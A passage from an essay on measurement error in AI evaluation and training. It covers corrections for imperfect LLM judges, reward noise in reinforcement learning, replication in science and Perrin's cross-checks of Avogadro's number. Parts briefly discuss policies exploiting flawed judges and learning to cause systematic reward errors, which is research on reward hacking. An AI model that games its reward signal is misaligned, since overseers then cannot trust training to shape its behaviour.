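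Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of experiment, replied that Weber's rivals had calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars and showing that they could detect the pulses. Weber analysed his data with a nonlinear procedure, which was worse at picking up such pulses than the linear procedure most of his rivals used. He answered that real waves might have a different shape that suited his procedure better. Some of the rivals then applied his procedure to their own data and still found no waves.

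Collins had anticipated the appeal to calibration. Calibrating the bar with an injected electrostatic pulse assumes that it responds to the pulse much as it would to a gravitational wave. But the pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Collins thought Weber could have defended his case for longer if he had rejected the calibration.

Weber could have rejected the calibration, but he would have had to suppose that real waves differed from the pulses in some way that let only his bars detect them. Physicists can criticise such a supposition on grounds other than whether it saves the disputed result, and Franklin's case rests on their having had good reasons of this kind. He accepts that the surrogate signal does not guarantee the right answer. Collins is right that the calibration depended on judging the pulses to be similar to real waves, but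 it seems to me a mistake to conclude that one such judgement is as good as another.

Most physicists had turned against Weber's claims by the mid-1970s. According to Nautilus, Weber and his collaborators published a detailed reply to some of the criticisms in 1976, and he never stopped working on the subject. Physicists first detected gravitational waves directly in September 2015, with the far more sensitive LIGO detectors.

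### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Developers can calibrate an AI judge by giving it answers that people have already marked right or wrong and counting its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A judge's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a J of 0.

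The judge's pass rate has two sources, right answers that it accepts and wrong answers that it fails to reject:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

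The denominator is J. Suppose a judge accepts 60 percent of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true rate of correct answers is 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 462 are right and the judge accepts 438 of them, but it also accepts 162 of the 538 wrong ones.

If the specificity is really 0.65, the true rate is 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42 percent. A developer who tests a hundred wrong answers could easily estimate a specificity of 0.70 instead, since the standard error of that estimate is about 0.046 and the two values are only slightly more than one standard error apart.

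*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for language-model judges and shows that, without it, an imperfect judge generally overrates weak models, because it accepts some of their many wrong answers, and underrates strong ones. With the judge in the example, the errors cancel when a model's true rate is about 86 percent. Uncorrected scores also shrink the difference between models, multiplying it by J. If two models are right 40 and 60 percent of the time, this judge passes 56 and 69 percent of their answers, so a 20-point gap appears to be 13 points.

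Running the judge on more answers removes only part of the uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, and it passes 30 percent of an unlimited supply of answers. The developers still need about 200 human-labelled answers to get a 95 percent confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They can need somewhat fewer if they start with a small pilot sample, perhaps ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and then label more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

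### When J is small

Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.65, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected one. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, J is only 0.10. An observed rate of 50 percent then gives a corrected rate of 50 percent, but 52 percent gives 70, and 60 percent gives an impossible 150. This judge's verdicts barely depend on whether an answer is right, and no formula can supply the missing information. J also affects how fast a policy learns from an unreliable verifier.

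Other estimators work better when the judge is poor. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate on the new answers and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overrated the labelled ones. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the same data. In their simulations, it also had less bias in samples of realistic size.

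To see why that proviso matters, take the judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70 again, and suppose that 80 percent of the labelled answers are right. The judge passes 82 percent of them, so it overrates this set by 2 points. If the developer subtracts 2 points from the 60 percent it passes on the new answers, she gets 58 percent, but the true rate is 46 percent. Rogan–Gladen gives the right figure because it corrects using only the judge's error rates, which have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

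But the error rates can change as well. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded the answers of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from a standard benchmark. In mathematics, each judge had a roughly similar J for both models. In biology, one judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and the interval around the lower figure included zero. Calibrating a judge on one model's answers and reusing the result for the other could therefore badly distort a comparison between them. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected estimate put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence.

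In Fiedler's simulations, the true difference between two models was 5 points and the judge's J was 0.3 for one of them. As the judge's J for the other model rose, the shared correction became more biased, until it did worse than the uncorrected scores. PPI++ performed better, partly because it uses labelled answers from the model under evaluation. Reusing a calibration therefore saves less labelling than it seems to, since developers need labels for each model to find out whether they can reuse it.

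### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects an average, but training needs a score for each output. In the 46 percent example, applying the formula to single verdicts would turn an acceptance into a reward of 1.08 and a rejection into −0.46. A wrong answer that the judge accepts would still get a higher reward than a right answer that the judge rejects.

A judge that reports how sure it is provides more information. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used such probabilities to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. Their judge estimated the probability *p* that a final answer was correct without seeing the answer key. They presented the options "correct" and "incorrect" in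 both orders and averaged the results, since judges often favour an option for its position. They then converted *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiplied by one number, added another, and converted the result back to a probability. They chose the two numbers to fit 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark |
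|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The new judge did about as well as the answer key. It was better calibrated on the policy's own outputs than the ordinary judge: the average gap between probability and frequency was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. Over 100 training steps, the new judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it.

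The experiment does not establish that calibration produced the gain. The ordinary judge went through the same calibration but differed in how the researchers extracted its probabilities. Its 1.3-point deficit was also within the noise. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers' company built the judge.

Performance was weaker when they trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge gave answers to these problems an average 28 percent chance of being right, but only 17 percent were. Accuracy was 74.1 percent after training with the judge and 75.3 percent after training with the answer key, although a gap of that size could be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the judge's overconfidence to having calibrated it on problems of mixed difficulty.

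*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather forecast that goes wrong in a similar way. A forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain in two kinds of conditions. It rains on 20 percent of the days in one and 40 percent in the other, so the forecasts match the overall frequency but are wrong in both conditions. A judge can also be perfectly calibrated without giving a policy anything to learn from. This happens if half of all answers are right and the judge gives every answer 0.5. Thies and colleagues found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but imperfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark, so developers have reason to measure both.

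### Wrong answers in the answer key

All these methods treat the reference labels as correct. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, and in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgements of individual steps in mathematical reasoning.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a higher error rate in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. One researcher reviewed a random sample of 600 items and proposed corrections, which a second researcher checked. They corrected 372 of the items, or 62 percent. Models trained on the original labels were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

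Zhu and Kang also examined a set of mathematical answers that earlier researchers had collected as examples of incorrect answers. They excluded 16.4 percent of the set, mostly because those answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another format. The earlier researchers had used the set to argue that models can learn from entirely incorrect labels, so the mistake affected their conclusion as well as their data.

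Label errors can make a correction harmful. If developers calibrate a perfect judge on a set in which half the answers are right, using labels that are wrong 10 percent of the time, the judge appears to have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90. If 80 percent of the answers in a new set are right, the judge passes 80 percent, but the formula raises this correct figure to 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5 percent. When the judge and the labellers make the same mistakes, the judge instead looks more accurate than it is.

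### Checkers that reject a full stop

Developers can avoid human labels for some tests by constructing cases whose correct verdict they know in advance. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. A checker that rejects the rewritten answer must be wrong. Xin tested four widely used checker set-ups this way, scoring each only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle.

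| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three-stage checker using the SymPy algebra library | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

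The bottom two rows show the two configurations of one library that failed Regnault's test. In the LaTeX version, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. The SymPy checker failed because it crashed on some equivalent answers. It accepted all the others. A developer who knew only the acceptance rates would not know whether to repair the comparison or the program that reads the answers.

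The SymPy checker also produced false positives because it accepts numbers that differ from the key by up to one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate on these cases, 16 percent, doesn't show this split.

Xin's rewritten answers resemble the pulses that Weber's rivals injected into their bars. They show that a checker fails on certain inputs, but real models add stray full stops or spaces less often than Xin's test did, so the acceptance rates don't estimate how many right answers each checker rejects in training. To estimate that, developers have to examine their own policy's outputs and repeat the calibration if they change a setting.

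### Calibration goes out of date

An unchanged checker can become less accurate when the answers it checks change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Most of the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to spot. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason coherently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound.

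A correction based on the old specificity would hide the change. Suppose the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.95 and the stronger model is right 60 percent of the time. The judge passes 95 percent of the model's right answers and 83 percent of its wrong ones, or about 90 percent of all its answers. With the outdated specificity of 0.68, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated true rate of about 92 percent.

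Zhou and colleagues compared two different models, not one model before and after training, so Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that checkers with an answer key drift similarly. They report drift during training where the policy's own majority answer served as the label. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. They recommend that developers estimate J on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

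*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a similar check for each new policy. Developers first use a small set of trusted labels to convert the judge's scores into estimates of those labels. When a new policy arrives, they collect a few more labels and test whether the estimates are still right on average. If not, they recalibrate or make no claim about how good the policy is. In a test with five policies, the calibration carried over to ordinary variants of the original but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, and the check detected the error. Without calibration, the 95 percent confidence intervals did not contain the true value in any of 50 runs.

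Such a check takes much less work than labelling everything, but it only tests an average. A policy could pass it while the judge overrates some kinds of answer and underrates others, as in the weather example, and training would then favour the kinds the judge overrates.

### When people are the standard

The "true value" in Landesberg and Narayan's test came from GPT-5, so their results measure agreement with GPT-5. Lee and colleagues instead define a correct answer as one that people judge to be correct, and they assume that these people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. By that definition the labels cannot be wrong, and the corrected rate estimates how often people would approve.

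Developers usually want more than the labellers' approval. If the labellers favour confident answers, a judge that shares this preference will appear more accurate than one that doesn't, and the correction will move the pass rate towards what the labellers like. The technician's laboratory thermometer could also be biased, but she can have it compared with a better one, which can in turn be checked against physical states that any laboratory can reproduce, such as melting ice. Developers can replace hurried raters with experts, or give raters more time and better instructions, but the final standard will still be somebody's judgement.

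Developers can to some extent calibrate the raters whose judgments serve as the final check, as the philosopher Robert Cummins demands for the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence. For example, they can mix problems with known solutions into the raters' work and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity. But if they apply those estimates to judgments of whether a letter is tactful, they have to assume that the error rates are the same, which is Jalloh's problem of extending an instrument beyond the range where anyone can check it. A rater who reliably spots bad arithmetic may judge tact poorly, and developers have no letters whose tactfulness they know independently of anyone's opinion.

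## Repeat the measurement to separate chance from bias

Developers who cannot calibrate a rater's sense of tact can still have her judge the same letters again a week later, or have someone else judge them. Scientists also repeat measurements when they have nothing to calibrate against. Repetition shows how much a result varies by chance, and averaging the results reduces that variation. Whether averaging also reduces bias depends on what changes between measurements.

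### How far averaging helps

Suppose that an instrument has a bias *b* and that its readings scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of *s*. The average of *n* independent readings then differs from the true value by *b* plus the average of *n* chance errors. That average chance error has an expected value of zero and a variance of *s*²/*n*, so

expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*.

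The typical error is the square root of this quantity. If *b* is 0.3 and *s* is 1, it is 1.04 for a single reading and √(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.316 for the average of a hundred. Averaging ten thousand readings reduces it only to 0.300. By then almost all the remaining error is bias, so an observer who wants a better answer should look for the cause of the bias instead of taking more readings.

Measurements from other laboratories can sometimes reduce error that more readings from one laboratory cannot. Suppose ten laboratories each build their own instrument and take a hundred readings, and their biases average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical error of the overall average is √(0.09/10 + 1/1000) = 0.10. If one laboratory had taken all thousand readings, the typical error would have been 0.30. The error is smaller with ten laboratories because their biases vary by chance from one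 to another and so tend to average out.

This works only for the part of the bias that differs between laboratories. If all ten bought the same badly shaded sensor, their average would be as wrong on a sunny afternoon as any single reading. Replication by another team is therefore usually a stronger test than repeating the measurement with the same apparatus, but how much stronger depends on what the two teams have in common.

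### When other teams repeat a study

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. Only 36 percent of the replications did, and their effects were on average about half as large.

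A more recent project covered the social and behavioural sciences as a whole. It was part of SCORE, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The project selected papers at random, but the final sample also depended on which studies were feasible to repeat and which ones researchers were willing to take on. Reviewers checked each replication plan in advance. The median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

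The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1 percent of the claims, or 49.3 percent of the papers when each paper counts once. For about 10 percent of the papers they found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and for the other 40 percent they found no significant effect. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two variables have in common, so that share fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent.

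These success rates depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The most lenient criterion pools the new data with the original data, so the original result counts as part of the evidence that it replicated. The strictest requires the original estimate to lie within the replication's confidence interval, so a replication that finds a clear but smaller effect can fail.

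Some of the decline would occur even if all the original researchers had done careful work. Suppose many teams study a true correlation of 0.10 with about a hundred participants each, which gives their estimates a standard error of about 0.10. If journals publish only estimates above 0.20, about one team in six will be published, and the average published estimate will be 0.25. None of the studies was biased, but the published average is 0.15 too high because the journals selected studies whose chance errors raised their estimates. A large replication would find a correlation close to 0.10. The numbers in this example were chosen to match SCORE's two medians, so it shows only that selection could produce such a decline. Tyner and colleagues also mention unreliable measures, weak quality control and questionable research practices.

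A failed replication is a good reason to expect a smaller effect, or none, under the conditions of the new study, but it does not show that the original claim was false. The replication itself could have gone wrong through chance or poor design, or the effect could depend on something that has changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour in the United States that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered in the original study, which is a question of theory. A critic who dislikes the new result can always object to the team's choice, sometimes correctly.

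Successful replications can also mislead. Two teams that use the same misleading questionnaire may agree closely because their results share the same bias, as the readings of two badly shaded thermometers do. Reanalysing the original data is an even weaker check. It can expose a mistake in the calculations or a result that depends on one method of analysis, but it can't remove the chance errors in the original sample. SCORE covered reanalysis in separate papers, which the Center for Open Science lists under reproducibility and robustness.

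### Random errors in a reward

Training by reward repeats the measurement many times. In one experiment described below, a policy made two passes through about 10,000 programming problems and wrote eight programs for each problem on each pass, so the verifier gave more than 160,000 verdicts. If many of those verdicts are wrong by chance, the errors may largely cancel out.

Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's errors random if they depend on nothing except whether the output is right. The verifier then accepts every wrong output with the same probability, the false positive rate, and rejects every right output with the same probability, the false negative rate. If the intended reward is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong output's expected observed reward is the false positive rate, and a right output's is higher by Youden's J. For either kind of output, then,

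expected observed reward = false positive rate + J × intended reward.

The false positive rate raises every expected score by the same amount, so it cancels when the training algorithm subtracts the average. The remaining signal is J times what a perfect verifier would have given.

For example, if a policy is right 40 percent of the time and the verifier is perfect, right outputs score 0.6 above the average and wrong outputs 0.4 below it. If the verifier instead accepts 20 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 10 percent of right ones, J is 0.7. The expected scores are then 0.9 for right outputs and 0.2 for wrong ones, and the average is 0.48. Right outputs are 0.42 above the average and wrong ones 0.28 below it, which is 0.7 times the original differences. Training still pushes the policy towards right outputs, but less strongly.

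A single update can point the wrong way by chance. But over many similar updates, the consistent part of the signal grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the chance errors grow only with the square root of that number. The same arithmetic made *s*²/*n* shrink.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, also divides the scores by their standard deviation within each group of outputs. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors then multiply the signal by J times the ratio of the standard deviation without errors to the standard deviation with them. In the example, this changes the factor only from 0.70 to 0.69. But the factor is 0.45 for a policy that is right 95 percent of the time, and 0.36 for one that is right 5 percent of the time. Random errors therefore slow learning most on tasks that the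 policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Real verifiers' errors are not fully independent. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of answer checkers in which failures on eight outputs for the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although this may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems. With that correlation, eight verdicts give about as much information about the checker's failure rate as 1.7 independent ones.

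### Learning, standing still and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors affect a whole course of training with GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, a policy gives a wrong answer to a task with probability *p*, which changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Apart from the minus sign, J is the only part of this expression that can be negative, so it determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, and the policy gets worse. Nothing happens when *p* is exactly 1, because a policy that never produces a right answer gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

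According to this model, random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

They tested the model on Python programming. They treated test suite verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for 1,410 steps, and repeated each condition five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Before training, the language model solved about 12.8 percent of new problems on its first attempt.

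| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The policy improved in every condition with a positive J, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. The collapse was much larger than a J of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues think this may be partly because answers that reached the length limit automatically got a reward of zero, even if they were on the way to a right solution. That would have lowered the effective J further.

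The experiment did not test whether noisy training eventually matches clean training. All the runs stopped at the same number of steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what would have happened later.

The two conditions with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and false positives did more damage than false negatives. At the start of training, about 13 programs in a hundred were right. A verifier that rejected 70 percent of right programs but made no other errors would reward about 4 of those hundred, all right. One that accepted 70 percent of wrong programs would reward all 13 right ones but also about 61 wrong ones. The difference in average reward between right and wrong programs is the same in both cases, but the rewards vary much more in the second, so σ is larger and J / σ is smaller. The model predicts that a policy initially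 learns about 2.3 times as fast from the verifier with only false negatives. This probably overstates the advantage, because that verifier gives no reward to many groups of eight programs, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

Rad and colleagues connect the result to a different part of their theory, about the end of training, but this seems to be a mistake. That part predicts that wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives, which would favour the condition that did worse.

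Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also varied the two error rates separately in programming tasks. Ten pairs of conditions differed only in which rate was higher. The run with more false negatives reached the higher peak reward in six pairs, the run with more false positives did so in three, and one pair tied. They conclude that these comparisons do not establish a general preference for either kind of error. False positives plausibly do more harm than false negatives early in training on hard tasks, where wrong outputs far outnumber right ones, but the evidence for a universal rule is weak.

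### How much noise a policy can tolerate

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that a model can learn even when many of its rewards are reversed. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and, for a random 40 percent of the questions, reversed the reward of every output, so that right answers got 0 and wrong answers got 1. The other 60 percent of questions outweighed these, leaving an average J of 0.2. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with a peak of 75.9 percent without any reversals. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, as expected with an average J of zero.

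It is doubtful how much of this improvement came from the rewards being right more often than not. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that only counted phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2 percent before declining. They infer that the model had mostly learned to reason in pretraining and that the rewards brought this ability out. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that noise did not prevent the improvement than that a noisy reward can teach a model new mathematics.

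This tolerance did not extend to Llama-3.1-8B. It learned less than the Qwen models even with accurate rewards, and its accuracy fell to zero when rewards were reversed on 30 percent of questions. The average J was 0.4, so the theory predicted only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. The theory describes average behaviour over many small steps, and a policy that is seldom right may drift far because of chance errors before the average signal has much effect.

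They also trained policies on open-ended requests, using reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85 percent accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4 points better than one trained with a 75 percent accurate model, but 25 points better than one trained with a 65 percent accurate model. These reward models made their own mistakes, which probably had patterns, so the comparison is closer to practice than the reversed rewards but is weaker evidence about random error.

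Random errors can also lower the best result that a policy will ever reach. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original model, known as a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The errors weaken the reward's pull but not the penalty's. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, the final odds of a right answer are

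initial odds × e^(J/β).

With β at 0.25, a policy that starts out right 20 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 4) ends up right 93 percent of the time if the verifier is perfect, but only 65 percent if J is 0.5. Longer training would not change this. Halving β would restore the 93 percent, but a developer has to know J to make that adjustment. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a fixed penalty also ends at a lower accuracy when J is less than 1, though still above the original model's.

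In their experiments, which used such a penalty and flipped verdicts at random, the drop in score varied widely between models. When the verifier accepted 30 percent of wrong answers and rejected 40 percent of right ones, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on a mathematics benchmark and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs left out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the policy. In a short test, clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so its absence may account for some of the loss.

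El Mansouri and colleagues propose correcting each reward by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J, the same formula that Rogan and Gladen used for pass rates. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and with one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction multiplies the reward's contribution by 1/J, which makes it stronger relative to the penalty. It raised accuracy in all their tests under these conditions. In one, a small Llama model scored 60.1 percent with random errors and 70.6 percent after the correction, which was higher than the 65.7 percent it scored with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction may improve generalisation. Another possibility is that the penalty was too strong, in which case a stronger reward would also have helped the run with perfect rewards.

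This weakens one argument that training cannot correct an AI system's values. Even if Yudkowsky is right in his point 18 that no reward signal is reliable, an unreliable signal can still correct a learner. Random instrument error need not prevent this as long as J is positive, the policy sometimes produces the right behaviour, and the training is long enough and not too tightly restrained. The arithmetic is the same whether the reward is for mathematics or tact, although developers would struggle to establish that J is positive for tact.

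Yudkowsky's point 20 still holds because it concerns systematic errors, which a policy may even learn to cause. The pessimistic argument therefore has to rest on systematic errors, and on the possibility that different goals earn the same accurate scores, rather than just on rewards sometimes being wrong.

### Has training research replicated its own results?

Rerunning a training experiment with a new seed is like taking another reading with the same apparatus. Testing the result with a different model, task and code is closer to replication by another team. Gupta and Joshi found that, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and that several central results come from a single seed. Both facts make the evidence weaker than it appears from the number of studies.

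Plesner and colleagues used one seed throughout their comparison. With a false negative rate of 50 percent, the peak reward was 0.896 at a false positive rate of 5 percent, 0.860 at 15 percent and 0.888 at 30 percent. Doubling the false positive rate from 15 to 30 percent is unlikely to have helped the policy, so chance can probably shift a result by about 0.03. Few of the differences between their paired conditions are that large.

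Peak scores are also a little too high on average, for the same reason that published correlations are. Accuracy fluctuates during training, and a researcher who reports the highest value picks a moment when chance raised the score. Both peaks in the reversed-reward experiment, 72.0 and 75.9 percent, are subject to this bias, so the difference between them may be more reliable than either figure.

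Studies also disagree about how much errors on individual outputs matter. Lv and colleagues expected such errors to have little effect, so they reversed the rewards of whole questions instead. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10 percent of individual outputs lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas reversing up to 15 percent of whole groups lowered it by less than 2 points. The two teams used different tasks and algorithms, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

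Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, came closer to a real replication. They tested several surprising claims about rewards on a Qwen model and a Llama model, in both mathematics and logic. Accurate rewards did at least as well as any alternative on every benchmark. One alternative was to treat the model's own most common answer as correct. This raised the Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 40.8 to 69.4 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for accurate rewards. But on a set of logic puzzles where the same model started at 1.5 percent, it reached only 2.8 percent with its own majority answers and 42.6 percent with accurate rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can improve despite poor rewards mainly on tasks where it can already find a right answer within several attempts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly notes that methods for training Qwen2.5 with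 noisy rewards fail to transfer to the Llama or OLMo model families.

The claim that J's sign matters has better support than any estimate of how much noise harms learning. Rad and colleagues studied programming with GRPO, and Lv and colleagues studied mathematics with an older algorithm. Both found that a Qwen2.5 model could learn from rewards with a positive J and learned little or nothing when J was zero. But both used the same model family, and other researchers have seen Qwen models improve with completely random rewards. A developer who plans to train a different model with a noisy verifier could reasonably expect the direction of learning to carry over, but should run a test with several seeds before relying on any figure for how much noise is safe.

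## Cross-check with instruments that fail in different ways

Running a training experiment with more seeds cannot expose a fault in the verifier that every run uses. A cross-check can expose such a fault by measuring the same quantity with a method that depends on different assumptions. For example, the owner of the sun-heated thermometer could estimate the air temperature from the speed of sound, which doesn't depend on how warm her sensor is. Agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence than another hundred thermometer readings. How much stronger depends on how likely both methods were to be wrong in the same way.

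### How Perrin weighed a molecule

At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that atoms were real. Chemists knew the relative weights of atoms, but their formulas would have stayed the same if every atom had been a thousand times smaller, as the physicist Jean Perrin pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926). To find the actual weights, physicists needed Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. The kinetic theory, which explains how gases behave by the motion of their molecules, had given values from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²². Some of this uncertainty came from simplifying assumptions, such as that molecules are spheres, so better measurements could not have removed all of it.

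Perrin's solution was to compare a molecule with a grain large enough to see through a microscope. A gas gets thinner with height, and the heavier its molecules, the shorter the distance over which its density halves. In oxygen at 0 °C, that distance is 5 kilometres. Tiny solid grains in water jiggle because water molecules bombard them, and Perrin supposed that they would thin out with height in the same way. If the number of grains halves every 5 microns, a distance a billion times shorter than 5 kilometres, then each grain weighs a billion times as much as an oxygen molecule, after an allowance for buoyancy. The weight of a grain therefore gives the weight of a molecule.

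In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (1910), Perrin describes how he did this with gamboge, a yellow resin. He sorted the grains by size in a centrifuge and counted 13,000 at four heights, 30 microns apart. The relative numbers were 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, roughly halving at each step. To find the weight of a grain he needed its radius, which he measured in two ways. Counting the grains in a known mass of resin gave 0.212 microns. Stokes's law, which relates a sphere's size to how fast it sinks, gave 0.213. According to the Einstein Papers, after critics challenged him, Perrin had checked that the law held for his particles.

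This series of measurements gave 70.5 × 10²². By 1926 Perrin could list results from many other methods as well:

| What physicists measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| How grains thin out with height in a dilute suspension | 68 |
| How grains thin out in a denser suspension | 62 |
| Chance variation in the number of grains in a small volume | 60 |
| How far grains wander | 64 |
| How much grains rotate | 65 |
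| How gases scatter light, including the blue of the sky | 65 |
| How a fluid near its critical point scatters light | 75 |
| Black-body radiation | 64 |
| Electric charge on microscopic dust | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 |

The modern value is 60.2.

### Why the agreement was evidence

Perrin thought that people would be convinced if "entirely different paths" led to the same value. If a method based on a false assumption were equally likely to give any value in the old range of 40 to 120, the chance of its result falling within 5 of another method's result would be about one in eight. The chance of three such methods all falling within 5 of a fourth would be about one in 500. But if molecules exist and the methods are roughly right, we would expect the results to agree.

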